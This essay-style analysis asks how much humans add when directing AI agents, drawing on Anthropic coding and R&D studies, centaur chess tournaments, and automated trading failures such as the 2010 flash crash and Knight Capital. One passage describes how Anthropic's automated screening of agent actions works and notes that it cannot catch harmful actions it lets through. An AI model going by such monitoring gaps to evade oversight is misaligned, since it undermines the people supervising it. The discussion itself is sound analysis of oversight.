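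Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the person achieved what they set out to do and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. In comparable sessions, novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' sessions still ended in verified success, compared with 15% of experts'. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, while everyone else abandoned 5 to 7%.

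Working in a coding profession mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those run by people in software-related jobs were verified successes, compared with 29% of those run by people in other jobs. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script has to enforce can direct an agent well without knowing the programming language. People may therefore contribute most by knowing the problem. A working knowledge of it seems to provide most of the benefit, since experts did only slightly better than people in the middle of the scale.

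These results call for caution, partly because Claude inferred both expertise and success from the same transcripts. The expertise rating depended in part on whether the person corrected Claude or the reverse, so a session that went well could make someone look more expert than they were. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards. The analysis excludes non-interactive use, a substantial share of activity. Nobody gives instructions during these runs, so including them would probably lower the human share of decisions.

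A person can also formally make a decision without having much influence on it. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. Each key decision had two defensible options, and the researchers chose at random which one the agent would favour. The analysts mostly chose the agent's option, and few mentioned the agent when they later gave their reasons. Because both options were defensible, this isn't automation bias in the strict sense, and the results weren't necessarily worse. But counting these decisions as the analysts' own would overstate their share of the planning.

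Some older data suggest how much having a person in the conversation helps. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* describes Anthropic's analysis of two million transcripts from November 2025. When requests came through the programming interface, Claude's success rate fell to 50% on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. Anthropic estimated that in ordinary chats, the rate would fall to 50% only on tasks of about 19 hours. The researchers attributed the difference to users, who can correct the model along the way.

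This agrees with Liang's argument about compounding errors. But the fivefold difference in task length probably overstates what people add. Users chose which tasks to bring to a chat, and may have avoided ones they expected Claude to fail. The models were also much weaker than today's, and a newer model may notice many of the mistakes that users had to point out then.

### Human direction in AI research

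AI research is a harder test because it involves many decisions that nobody has made before. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. "Led" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. AI did at least large parts of the task in more than 90% of the work. That includes the 26% that Claude led and roughly two-thirds of all the work, in which AI was under close human direction. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work that Anthropic measured.

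People can't approve every step that agents take at this scale. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time that month, and the company has around 3,500 employees. Anthropic screens each action before an agent takes it, which required more than a billion decisions in August. Split equally among employees, that would be over 13,000 decisions each per working day, so software must do nearly all of the screening. The screening blocked about one action in 47,000, or some 21,000 in total. People could easily review all of the blocked actions, about six per employee that month, but this would not reveal any harmful actions that the screening had let through.

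In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had sped up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, which is a threshold in its safety policy. Newer findings have superseded that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation with access to internal data and staff, found that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

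METR's best estimate for the overall pace is also about double, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

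Five days later, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share listing that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The company did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest released model, met the threshold on its own, but called this assessment uncertain.

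Anthropic's research therefore sped up even though people remained in control of it, but it sped up much less than employees thought their own work had. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls and interviews in which staff who used the most capable internal model thought, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. If the overall pace had doubled because one part of the research became 12 times as fast and the rest did not change, the unchanged part would have taken about 45% of the original time.

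It would be wrong to treat that 45% as the human share. Some of it could be experiments that take a fixed time to run. Twelve times as much research may also produce less than 12 times as much progress, because the easiest improvements come first. And employees may overestimate how much the model helps them, since they can't compare the same week with and without it.

METR did not find significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. This is compatible with what Wilmers and colleagues claim, because human attention can limit what agents produce even while total progress accelerates, as each minute of attention sets off more work. It is hard to say more because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this included the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's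 founders, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too.

McCandlish also gave the clearest statement that people still contribute something agents can't. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The evidence about the rest of the work is less direct, because METR compared Anthropic's progress with the company's own past, when people directed weaker models. Measuring what human direction adds now would require giving the same agents the same research problems with and without a person in charge.

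## Chess with computer help: does the human still add strength?

Chess tournaments have come close to making this comparison. Since 2005, some have let people using chess programs, known as engines, play against engines running alone. Both sides follow the same rules, and the result is clear. Players call a person working with engines a centaur. The person is both planner and reviewer, choosing what the engines analyse and approving every move.

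The idea of playing chess with computer help came from Garry Kasparov, who lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997 while he was world champion. A year later he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format he called "advanced chess", in which each player used a PC during the game. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but that the match with computers ended 3–3. He explains that the computers caught both players' tactical mistakes, so being better at calculation no longer helped him. This is plausible, although ten games are too few to rule out luck. No engine played alone in León, so the match couldn't show whether either man and his computer played better together than the computer would have alone.

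### Two amateurs with three computers

In 2005, the website Playchess held the first "freestyle" tournament, which allowed any combination of people and computers. The favourite was Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), a 16-processor Hydra playing alone scored 3.5 out of 8 in the main event. A 32-processor version, with a person intervening, scored 4, but its developers had installed it two days earlier and hadn't fully tested it. An unknown team called ZackS scored 6.5.

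ZackS then won the final 2.5–1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with another strong player. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the winners as two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen. Their ratings were 1,685 and just under 1,400, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters in the tournament. They used three ordinary computers.

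The two described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, either from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each then analysed different lines. When one found something promising, they examined it together and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They knew which kinds of position each engine misjudged, and they continued the analysis past the point where an engine would have stopped searching.

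Preparation mattered as much as anything the pair did during a game. Stephen had played more than 10,000 games with engines on Playchess, including hundreds in the opening that won the decisive game against Dobrov. By move 16 of that game, the pair had gained two minutes on the clock, while Dobrov had used about six. They later used the extra time to look for plans that worked. At move 23, nearly all their engine analysis favoured a quiet pawn move, but they chose a queen move that made Dobrov's only sensible plan harder to carry out.

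In very complicated positions, the team ran out of time before they could reach a conclusion. In an earlier match, they argued over a promising position and then chose the wrong move.

Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine but an inferior process. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he said he was sure this held in all fields of human-machine cooperation.

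One tournament is weak evidence for such a general law. Cramton and Stephen were weak at chess, but Stephen in particular had a lot of experience with engines, and few grandmasters had comparable experience. The result is good evidence that skill in directing engines can matter more than skill at chess, but it is less clear that a good process would work for people without that experience. Their team, ZackS, also didn't stay on top. By July 2007, after 65 rated freestyle games, it ranked 33rd of the 118 regular entrants.

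### Engines on their own start to win

Time was a problem for centaurs from the start. The second tournament, in 2006, gave each side 45 minutes plus 5 seconds a move, and four of the eight finalists were engines playing alone. Nickel, in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, reports that a team running Hydra won. Vasik Rajlich came second with Rybka, the engine he had written, and Rybka playing alone came third. The organisers planned to return to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move so that people could play "a more constructive role". How much a person added therefore depended partly on the time limit.

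In June 2007, an engine did even better when Mission Control, a 32-processor machine running Rybka by itself, won a main tournament with 112 participants, as ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports. But three weeks later it finished sixth of ten in the final, where centaurs took the top three places.

In *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, Nickel (2007) explains how Nick Carlin, an English IT expert playing as a centaur, beat Mission Control in the first round. Carlin chose a sharp opening, then played a fairly new move that took Mission Control out of its stored openings. Mission Control kept moving quickly when it needed a longer search. Carlin's attack depended on a sacrifice beyond the engine's horizon, the number of moves it could search ahead in the time it used. Two or three moves later the sacrifice came within that horizon, and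 Mission Control resigned. When another opponent tried the same opening in round seven, the machine varied its play and drew.

Not every entry in the final was purely a centaur or an engine, though. The fourth-place entry used a centaur in only two of its nine games and an engine in the rest. Carlin had played the first six rounds of the main tournament with an engine alone.

Tournament places also depend on luck and pairings, so it helps to examine the moves themselves. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (Regan, 2013) used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 and almost as many by engines alone from the same years. Freestyle teams made up 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choice of move, but their average error was slightly larger than the engines'. Many of the engine games allowed more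 thinking time, which could explain the difference in errors. Agreement with Stockfish is also an imperfect measure of strength, because a different move may be just as good. The comparison is consistent with a human contribution in those years but doesn't establish one.

### A small advantage in 2014

The most informative results come from the Freestyle Battle of 2014, in which 30 invited players each played all the others at 90 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. Before each round, players chose whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play automatically. Nickel counted the results after 18 of the 29 rounds in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). In 96 games between centaurs and engines, the centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13, a score of 53.5 to 42.5.

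That is 55.7%, but centaurs had White, which carries a small advantage, in 54 of the games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black. Giving the colours equal weight lowers their score to 54.4%, which corresponds to a lead of about 30 rating points. The standard error is almost 3 percentage points, so the entire lead could be due to chance.

Stronger hardware may have helped an engine as much as a human partner could. A private engine on machines with 16 and 20 processor cores played 30 of the 96 games, winning four, losing four and drawing 22. Against the other engines, the centaurs scored 58%.

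According to Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who directed the tournament, people could still add strength by giving critical positions more time, comparing engines that disagreed, choosing between moves that an engine rated equally, and aiming for positions that a particular opponent handled badly. Their advantage with White suggests that much of the benefit came from the opening.

People also slow their teams down, because handling the engines takes time, whereas an engine alone can use the opponent's thinking time without interruption. People make errors too. In one game, Erdogan Günes could have continued his attack with a queen check, but his engines rated the position as a draw whichever move he chose. The human in a centaur team was supposed to check such evaluations, but Günes trusted them, exchanged pieces and missed a win.

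*Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess, 2014) reports that Anson Williams of England won with a team of helpers. Juan Molina, who competed as Ozymandias, thought that accounts of the event overlooked its mistakes. In *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (2014), he accepted that the chess was of the highest quality 95% of the time but argued that the other 5% had a real influence on the standings. Some of the mistakes were unrelated to judgment, such as players missing their games.

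### Does the human now do harm?

Three years later, hardly any advantage was left. In the spring of 2017, a larger tournament with $20,000 in prizes again let entrants play in either mode. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a forum thread in which Ozymandias calculated unofficial performance ratings, lists two engines at the top after 20 rounds, with 2,600 and 2,594, excluding an entry that had played only one game. Three centaurs followed with 2,589, 2,588 and 2,587, but these differences are too small to be meaningful.

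| Event | Engines alone | People with engines | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Hydra: 3.5 out of 8 | ZackS: 6.5 out of 8, later champions | – |
| 2006 | Rybka third | Rajlich with Rybka second | – |
| 2007 final | Best engine-only entry sixth | First three places | 62% |
| 2014, after 18 rounds | 42.5 points | 53.5 points | 67% |
| 2017, after 20 rounds | Best rating 2,600 | Best rating 2,589 | About 89% |

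The three lowest ratings among entries with at least 18 games also belonged to centaurs. Weak hardware or inexperience could explain this, but it shows that adding a person does not guarantee a strong entry. The ratings may overstate centaurs' strength, because Ozymandias excluded or corrected games decided by a blunder, and most of these blunders were mouse slips.

In *$20,000 ICUC*, a discussion among participants after the event, Ozymandias still thought that a centaur played better than an engine. But he called the gap between the two leading centaurs and the best engines negligible, and said that playing as a centaur was "more a question of style than one of strength". Thomas Zipproth, who makes the opening book Cerebellum, wrote in the same discussion that players had to avoid mouse slips, lost connections and missed games because such errors would otherwise dominate the results.

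Zipproth had noticed a change about 18 months earlier. Except in a few types of position, such as very closed ones, he could solve every opening problem he found by calculating more lines and adding lost games to the book. Preparation of this kind had given ZackS much of its advantage, and a computer could now do most of it before the game began. Even an "engine alone" involves human work, because someone chooses the program, the hardware and the opening book. These tournaments therefore test only whether a person helps during the game.

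Some people go further and claim that the human now makes the engine worse. In *Gwern about centaurs*, avturchin (2018) reports the essayist Gwern's view that no useful combination of human and machine would last more than ten years, because the human would soon be only a liability. In chess, there is a sound argument for this. As an engine improves, it leaves fewer errors for a person to correct, but the person's mouse slips don't become rarer, so at some point the engine passes the break-even accuracy and would do better alone.

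The tournament results include such accidents, but they do not show that a careful person lowers a strong engine's score on average. They also do not cover today's engines, which use neural networks and are much stronger than those of 2017. A person can probably no longer improve these engines' moves often, but this is an inference from the trend, and the two sides were still level in the last of these results.

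Humans kept adding strength for longer than one might expect. Kasparov thought that matches between people and computers stopped being interesting after 2004 because the computers had become too strong. Ten years later, centaurs (human-computer teams) were still slightly ahead of computers playing alone, so people could still help the machine even after they had become much worse than it at chess overall.

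### Correspondence chess: days for each move

A person who needs several minutes to compare engines is at a disadvantage when the whole game lasts two or three hours. Correspondence chess removes this problem because players have days for each move, and the rules of its international federation do not forbid engines. If delay was the main limit on centaurs, the human's contribution should be easier to see in correspondence games.

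Jef Kaan, an active correspondence player who also took part in 2017, said in the participants' discussion that he thought he added his own opening analysis and his sense of when an attack might work. At critical points, he looked through several engines' evaluations for an aggressive move that fitted that sense. He thought Stockfish still had some positional flaws, but he expected the best engines to become harder and harder to beat. He also said that freestyle was developing the same draw problem as correspondence chess.

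Giving a person more time to think doesn't isolate the value of human judgment, because the engine also gets more time to correct many of the errors that the person might have caught. Nickel tested the position that Günes misjudged on an ordinary four-core computer. Stockfish needed about three minutes to find the winning check on its own. When someone entered the check and the obvious replies, it found the key sacrifice in about half a minute. Another engine, Houdini, took 80 minutes just to prefer the check. Knowing where to look is valuable when a move has to come within minutes, but it matters much less when an engine can run overnight.

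Draws between correspondence players can't show whether the human still adds strength. Both sides normally have engines and a person, so a draw may mean that neither person added anything or that both added the same amount. Engines playing each other also draw a lot. *Shashchess at WCCC 50 in Santiago*, a report by the team behind an engine derived from Stockfish, says the team expected a high draw rate at the world computer championship.

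Frequent draws make a small advantage hard to detect. If centaurs won 60% of their decisive games against engines, it would take about 100 decisive games to distinguish this from an even split with reasonable confidence. In 2014, 39% of games between centaurs and engines were decisive, so reaching 100 would take about 260 games. At the 2017 rate of 11%, it would take about 900, and at 2% it would take 5,000. The 2017 tournament had only 781 games, many of them between two centaurs or two engines, so a small human advantage or handicap could have gone unnoticed.

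An advantage of this size would also matter little in practice. If only 2% of games are decisive and centaurs win 60% of those, they score 50.2% overall.

### How far the result carries

Chess is about as well suited to replacing the human planner as a task can be. The rules define every legal move, and both players see the whole board, so the person has no private information to contribute. An engine can easily test a plan millions of times, and the final score shows whether it worked. The goal never changes. In Liang's terms, a player who has asked for the strongest move has no novel decisions left to make, because that request fully states what they want.

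A reader of avturchin's post objected that one can't easily generalise from full-information games with limited options to the whole range of human activity. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen should then not have told people to generalise from chess when centaurs were winning. This is a fair complaint about "Kasparov's law", but it doesn't answer the objection, because if the centaurs' early victories are weak evidence about offices and hospitals, their later decline is too.

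The objection is strongest for work whose goal is unsettled. A company can't play out a product launch a million times, and its managers may disagree afterwards about whether it succeeded. A physician can ask a patient about something that isn't in the file. In such work, a person may contribute information or decide what counts as a good result, and a better search algorithm doesn't replace either contribution.

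But parts of open-ended work resemble chess. The tests in the Bun port, for example, gave agents a fixed goal and an easy way to check their progress. If companies can turn more of their work into tasks like this, the human planner may add less there too, even if no one finds a general substitute for human judgment.

Even in chess, people still made the decisions outside the game itself. In 2017, when draws had become too common, the participants discussed prescribing openings and banning a defence that had made one of White's main openings harmless. An engine can calculate which openings lead to a draw, but whether a tournament full of draws is worth playing depends on what the players want from it.

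## Electronic trading: decisions too fast for people

In electronic markets, a trader can lose money by being a few millionths of a second late, however good the decision, whereas chess centaurs had minutes to choose a move and correspondence players have days. In the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks handled the large majority of financial trades, according to *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). Most major markets, including those for shares, futures and currencies, are now almost entirely electronic.

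### How a fast trader picks off an old quote

Most exchanges keep an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Firms called market makers post many of these offers. A market maker might offer to buy shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index for $99.99 and to sell them for $100.01. The two-cent difference, or spread, is its income, because each investor who trades with it gets a price one cent worse than the middle price.

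Then news arrives, and futures on the same index (contracts to buy or sell its value at a later date) jump in Chicago. A share in the fund is now worth $100.10, so the offer to sell at $100.01 is nine cents too low. The market maker sends a cancellation while other firms send orders to buy. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If an order to buy arrives before the cancellation, the buyer gains nine cents a share at the market maker's expense. Traders call this sniping or latency arbitrage.

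Being as fast as everyone else is not enough to avoid it. Budish (2023), in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, points out that if N equally fast firms see the same news, one of them is trying to cancel and the other N − 1 are trying to buy. The market maker therefore loses the race (N − 1)/N of the time, or five times out of six if there are six firms. It recovers these losses through the spread. In a simplified version of Budish's model, where every jump in value has the same size J, the spread s settles at the level where

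λᵢ × s/2 = λⱼ × (J − s/2)

Here λᵢ is how often investors trade and λⱼ is how often the value jumps. With a half-spread of one cent and jumps of ten cents, the two sides are equal when investors trade nine times for every jump. The market maker earns nine cents between jumps and loses nine cents when a jump comes if another firm acts first.

If a person has to approve each cancellation, the firm loses every race and on average earns nothing. A firm as fast as its five rivals cancels in time once in six jumps and keeps 1.5 cents per jump. The person's judgment would have to be worth at least that much to make up for the delay. It is hard to see how it could be, because there is very little to judge when anyone can see that the futures price has moved.

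### From milliseconds to microseconds

Cramton, Budish and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured such price gaps in exchange data, including gaps between S&P 500 futures and the fund that tracks the same index. According to the Richmond Fed's summary, the median gap shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but exploiting one remained as profitable as before. Each firm therefore still had a reason to become faster. In 2010, a company spent $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip for data between New York and Chicago from 16 to 13 milliseconds, but the cable was soon obsolete, according to Budish.

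Ordinary market data show only who won a race to trade, because an order that arrives too late leaves no trace in the order book. Aquilina and colleagues obtained all 2.2 billion messages, including failed attempts, between traders and the London Stock Exchange for 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to take the same offer, at least one succeeded and one failed, and the second message came too soon to be a reaction to the first.

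The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, there would have been at most about four a day. The first successful message beat the first failed one by an average of 79 microseconds, and by less than 46 microseconds in half of the races. In about 4% of races, a message that arrived later won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. The races in one share took a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22% of the trading volume.

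| | Time | How many fit into 250 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Simple human reaction, such as pressing a button when a light comes on | roughly 250 ms | 1 |
| Median price gap between futures and fund, 2005 | 97 ms | 2.6 |
| Median price gap between futures and fund, 2011 | 7 ms | 36 |
| Average winning margin, London, 2015 | 0.079 ms | about 3,200 |
| Fastest reaction to an exchange message, London, 2015 | 0.029 ms | about 8,600 |

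A person was therefore already too slow for the typical gap in 2005. Approving a trade also takes much longer than pressing a button, since the person has to read something first.

The times in London are very short partly because Aquilina and colleagues did not count anything slower than 500 microseconds as a race. When they raised the limit to three milliseconds, still far too short for a person to react, races made up 44% of trading volume.

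The average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner lost money within a second. A person reviewing each trade with perfect judgment might have avoided some of those losses, but other firms would have won all the profitable races before that person decided. Six firms won 82% of the races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the prizes total about £60 million a year in Britain and, with much more uncertainty, $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

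Slower firms stayed in the market, however. Participants outside the top six supplied 58% of the offers that other traders took in races. In the model, a firm that loses every race can still break even at the same spread that fast firms charge, because income from ordinary investors covers its losses. But these slower firms may not have relied on people, and someone who takes seconds to change a price could lose on several jumps in a row.

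### From single trades to strategies and limits

People now mostly make the decisions that take longer than a trading race. They choose strategies, write and test the code, decide how much money a program may put at risk, and stop it if something goes wrong. Aquilina and colleagues list skilled people, microwave links and buildings next to the exchanges among the things firms compete for to trade faster.

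Software has taken over part of the planning. A fund manager still makes the slower decision, such as whether to sell $4 billion of futures, but no longer controls the order and timing of the sales. A program picks the size and moment of each one. The manager also has to decide in advance how the program should behave in conditions nobody has seen yet.

This is not much of a loss for an investor who spends weeks choosing which companies to own. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost of the races at about half a basis point (0.005%) of the value traded, or £50 on a £1 million trade. The race has made human approval unworkable for one kind of decision, reacting to public news that everyone can interpret, but it hardly affects decisions where the investor knows or believes something others don't. The greater danger is that a mistake at the slower level can do a lot of damage before anyone corrects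 it.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Bad economic news from Europe unsettled US markets throughout 6 May 2010. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, recounts that sellers were having trouble finding buyers by mid-afternoon. A large investor then used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500) worth over $4 billion. The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). According to the New York Times, quoted by Drum (2010), the report found no market manipulation, only a firm trying to hedge its investments "in an aggressive and abrupt manner".

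According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., or roughly 45 a second. Longer-term investors sold about 80,000 in total, 13 times as many as in the same minutes on the previous three days. Other longer-term investors bought only about 50,000, so short-term traders had to absorb most of the rest.

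The short-term traders did not want to hold the contracts either. They passed them back and forth among themselves for about a minute and a half, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. This raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster. For example, suppose a program aims for 10% of all trading. If fast traders double the volume by selling to one another, the program doubles its own sales, even though no new buyer has arrived.

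At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through (IFM, 2011). The pause was meant to prevent a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and prices stabilised and then recovered.

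Nobody could have studied the market and made a considered decision in five seconds. People had used their judgment earlier, when they designed the pause, and the exchange's computers applied it. In slides presented that May, the SEC and CFTC (2010) also date the rebound to the pause. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but a safeguard that switches on after a steep fall will often come just before a recovery anyway, and there was no E-mini market without a pause for comparison.

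The pause didn't end the trouble in individual shares. Many firms held back from trading when their own automatic safety limits took effect. This was sensible for each firm, but together they left the market with even fewer buyers. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points before recovering to close 348 points down.

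The investor's program sold for 19 minutes, until 2:51, and the market was rising for the last few of them. People react too slowly to manage the individual sales, but 19 minutes is long enough for a person to stop a program, so human reaction time can't explain why the whole sale went on for so long.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes to stop a program

Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its failure on 1 August 2012 started with a software installation mistake, which the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail.

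| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers |
| 2005 | Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the last one |
| 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m. | Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled" |
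| 9:30 a.m. | The market opened, and the eighth server began sending orders without stopping |
| About 45 minutes later | Knight stopped the orders |

The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. On the eighth server, that setting started the old function, which no longer had a working counter, so the server kept sending orders to the market for each customer order even after it had bought or sold enough. From 212 small customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. It ended up with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million.

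Having a person approve the customers' orders would not have helped, because all 212 were genuine. The errors were in the millions of orders that the server produced from them. At one second each, a person would need 46 days without sleep to check 4 million trades. Software can quickly compare the orders leaving a system with those that entered it, which would have been a much better check. The SEC names this comparison as one of the controls that Knight lacked.

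Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account soon after the market opened, but the account combined positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where this one came from. The monitoring program gave no automatic warnings and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made some of its reports wrong. Knight stayed connected to the market while the technical team looked for the cause.

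The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could block an order. Knight added an average of about $2.5 million of unwanted positions every second that morning. An automatic limit at that level could have stopped the orders almost at once, before a person had finished reading the screen. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

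But people also failed at tasks they had plenty of time to do. Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation. The e-mails started arriving an hour and a half before the market opened, but staff generally didn't read such messages because Knight had not designed them as alerts.

### Limits before a trade, halts after a fall

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure in November 2010, six months after the flash crash and almost two years before Knight's losses. The market access rule requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that would put a customer or the broker over a credit or capital limit. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them. In practice, people set the limits in advance and software enforces them on each order.

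Knight was the first firm the SEC penalized under the rule, and it paid $12 million (SEC, 2013). Its chief executive signed a certificate for 2012, but the SEC found it defective. The case shows that a signature adds little if nobody has checked whether the limits can stop an order. The rule may still be effective, since failures that working limits prevented would rarely become public.

Trading halts take effect after prices have moved. None of the market-wide halts in place in May 2010 was triggered during the crash, according to a passage of the official report quoted by Benzinga. Regulators later lowered the thresholds, so that for most of the trading day a 7% fall in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes. US exchanges also pause trading in a single stock for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds.

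Unlike the five-second pause in Chicago, these halts give people time to look for the cause and decide whether to keep a program running. But nobody can trade during a halt, including investors with good reasons to buy. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020. Since the whole market stopped each time, we can't tell from these episodes how far prices would have fallen without the halt.

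### Making speed worth less

Limits and halts don't change the race. Cramton and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and executes them together at a single price. In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel its offer at $100.01 before the next auction. If it didn't, several firms wanting the cheap shares would have to outbid one another, pushing the price towards $100.10, so the market maker would lose little.

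A small lead in speed then rarely matters. A firm that is 50 microseconds faster than its rivals gains only if the news comes in the last 50 microseconds of the interval. With intervals of a tenth of a second, that is one case in 2,000.

Another design, an asymmetric speed bump, briefly delays orders that would take an existing offer but lets cancellations through immediately. With a one-millisecond delay, a market maker can cancel its offer in time even if it reacts almost a millisecond later than the fastest buyer.

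Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%, measured as the difference between the price they pay and the middle price. They calculated this from races under the existing system, not from results at an exchange that changed its rules, and they assumed that market makers would pass on the savings. Budish, Lee and Shim write in *Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that large exchanges have not adopted the new design. Aquilina and colleagues note that firms earning billions from the race have a strong incentive to preserve the existing system.

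Neither design would let people approve each order again. A tenth of a second is less than half the time a simple human reaction takes, so firms would still have to leave each order to a program. An exchange could hold auctions every few minutes instead, but investors would have to wait that long to trade, and prices would be out of date most of the time.

AI agents built on language models are probably also too slow for these races. An agent that needs a second to answer takes more than 12,000 times as long as the average winning margin in London. Such agents could more easily take over work that people do now, such as developing strategies, writing trading code and proposing limits. If an agent spends an hour on a strategy, 30 seconds of human approval adds less than 1% to the time, so delay would be a poor reason to leave the person out. But 30 seconds is very little time to find a fault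 like the one on Knight's eighth server, and a faulty program may make thousands of trades before anyone notices.

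## Does competition push the person out?

In fast electronic trading, competition has already ended human approval of individual orders. Several writers expect it to push people out of most other work too, though more slowly. Their argument has five premises:

1. A step that a person performs costs time and money.
2. AI becomes so good at planning and checking that the step adds less than it costs.
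3. At least one competitor removes the step.
4. That competitor gains profit, customers or power.
5. The others remove the step too, or lose ground until they no longer matter.

This can happen without anyone wanting it, because a manager who thinks human approval is valuable may still drop it when a rival does. But all five premises have to hold for the same piece of work, and any of them can fail. For example, dropping a $15 review lets a rival charge 15% less for a $100 service but only 0.3% less for a $5,000 one, and few customers would switch to save 0.3%.

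### From a slow approval to a loss of control

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* responds to Holden Karnofsky's proposal that AI should work as a tool, like Google Maps. The software works out the best plan and displays it, and a person decides whether to follow it. Gwern's economic objection starts from Amdahl's law, which implies that the time the person takes limits how fast the whole system can become.

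The pressure to remove the person grows as the AI improves. Suppose an AI takes nine hours to do a job and a person then takes one hour to approve the result. Skipping the approval saves 10% of the time. If a better AI takes only six minutes and the approval still takes an hour, skipping it makes the job 11 times faster. Gwern argues that at some point it becomes worth replacing the person even with an AI that is worse in many respects, as long as it is much faster or cheaper.

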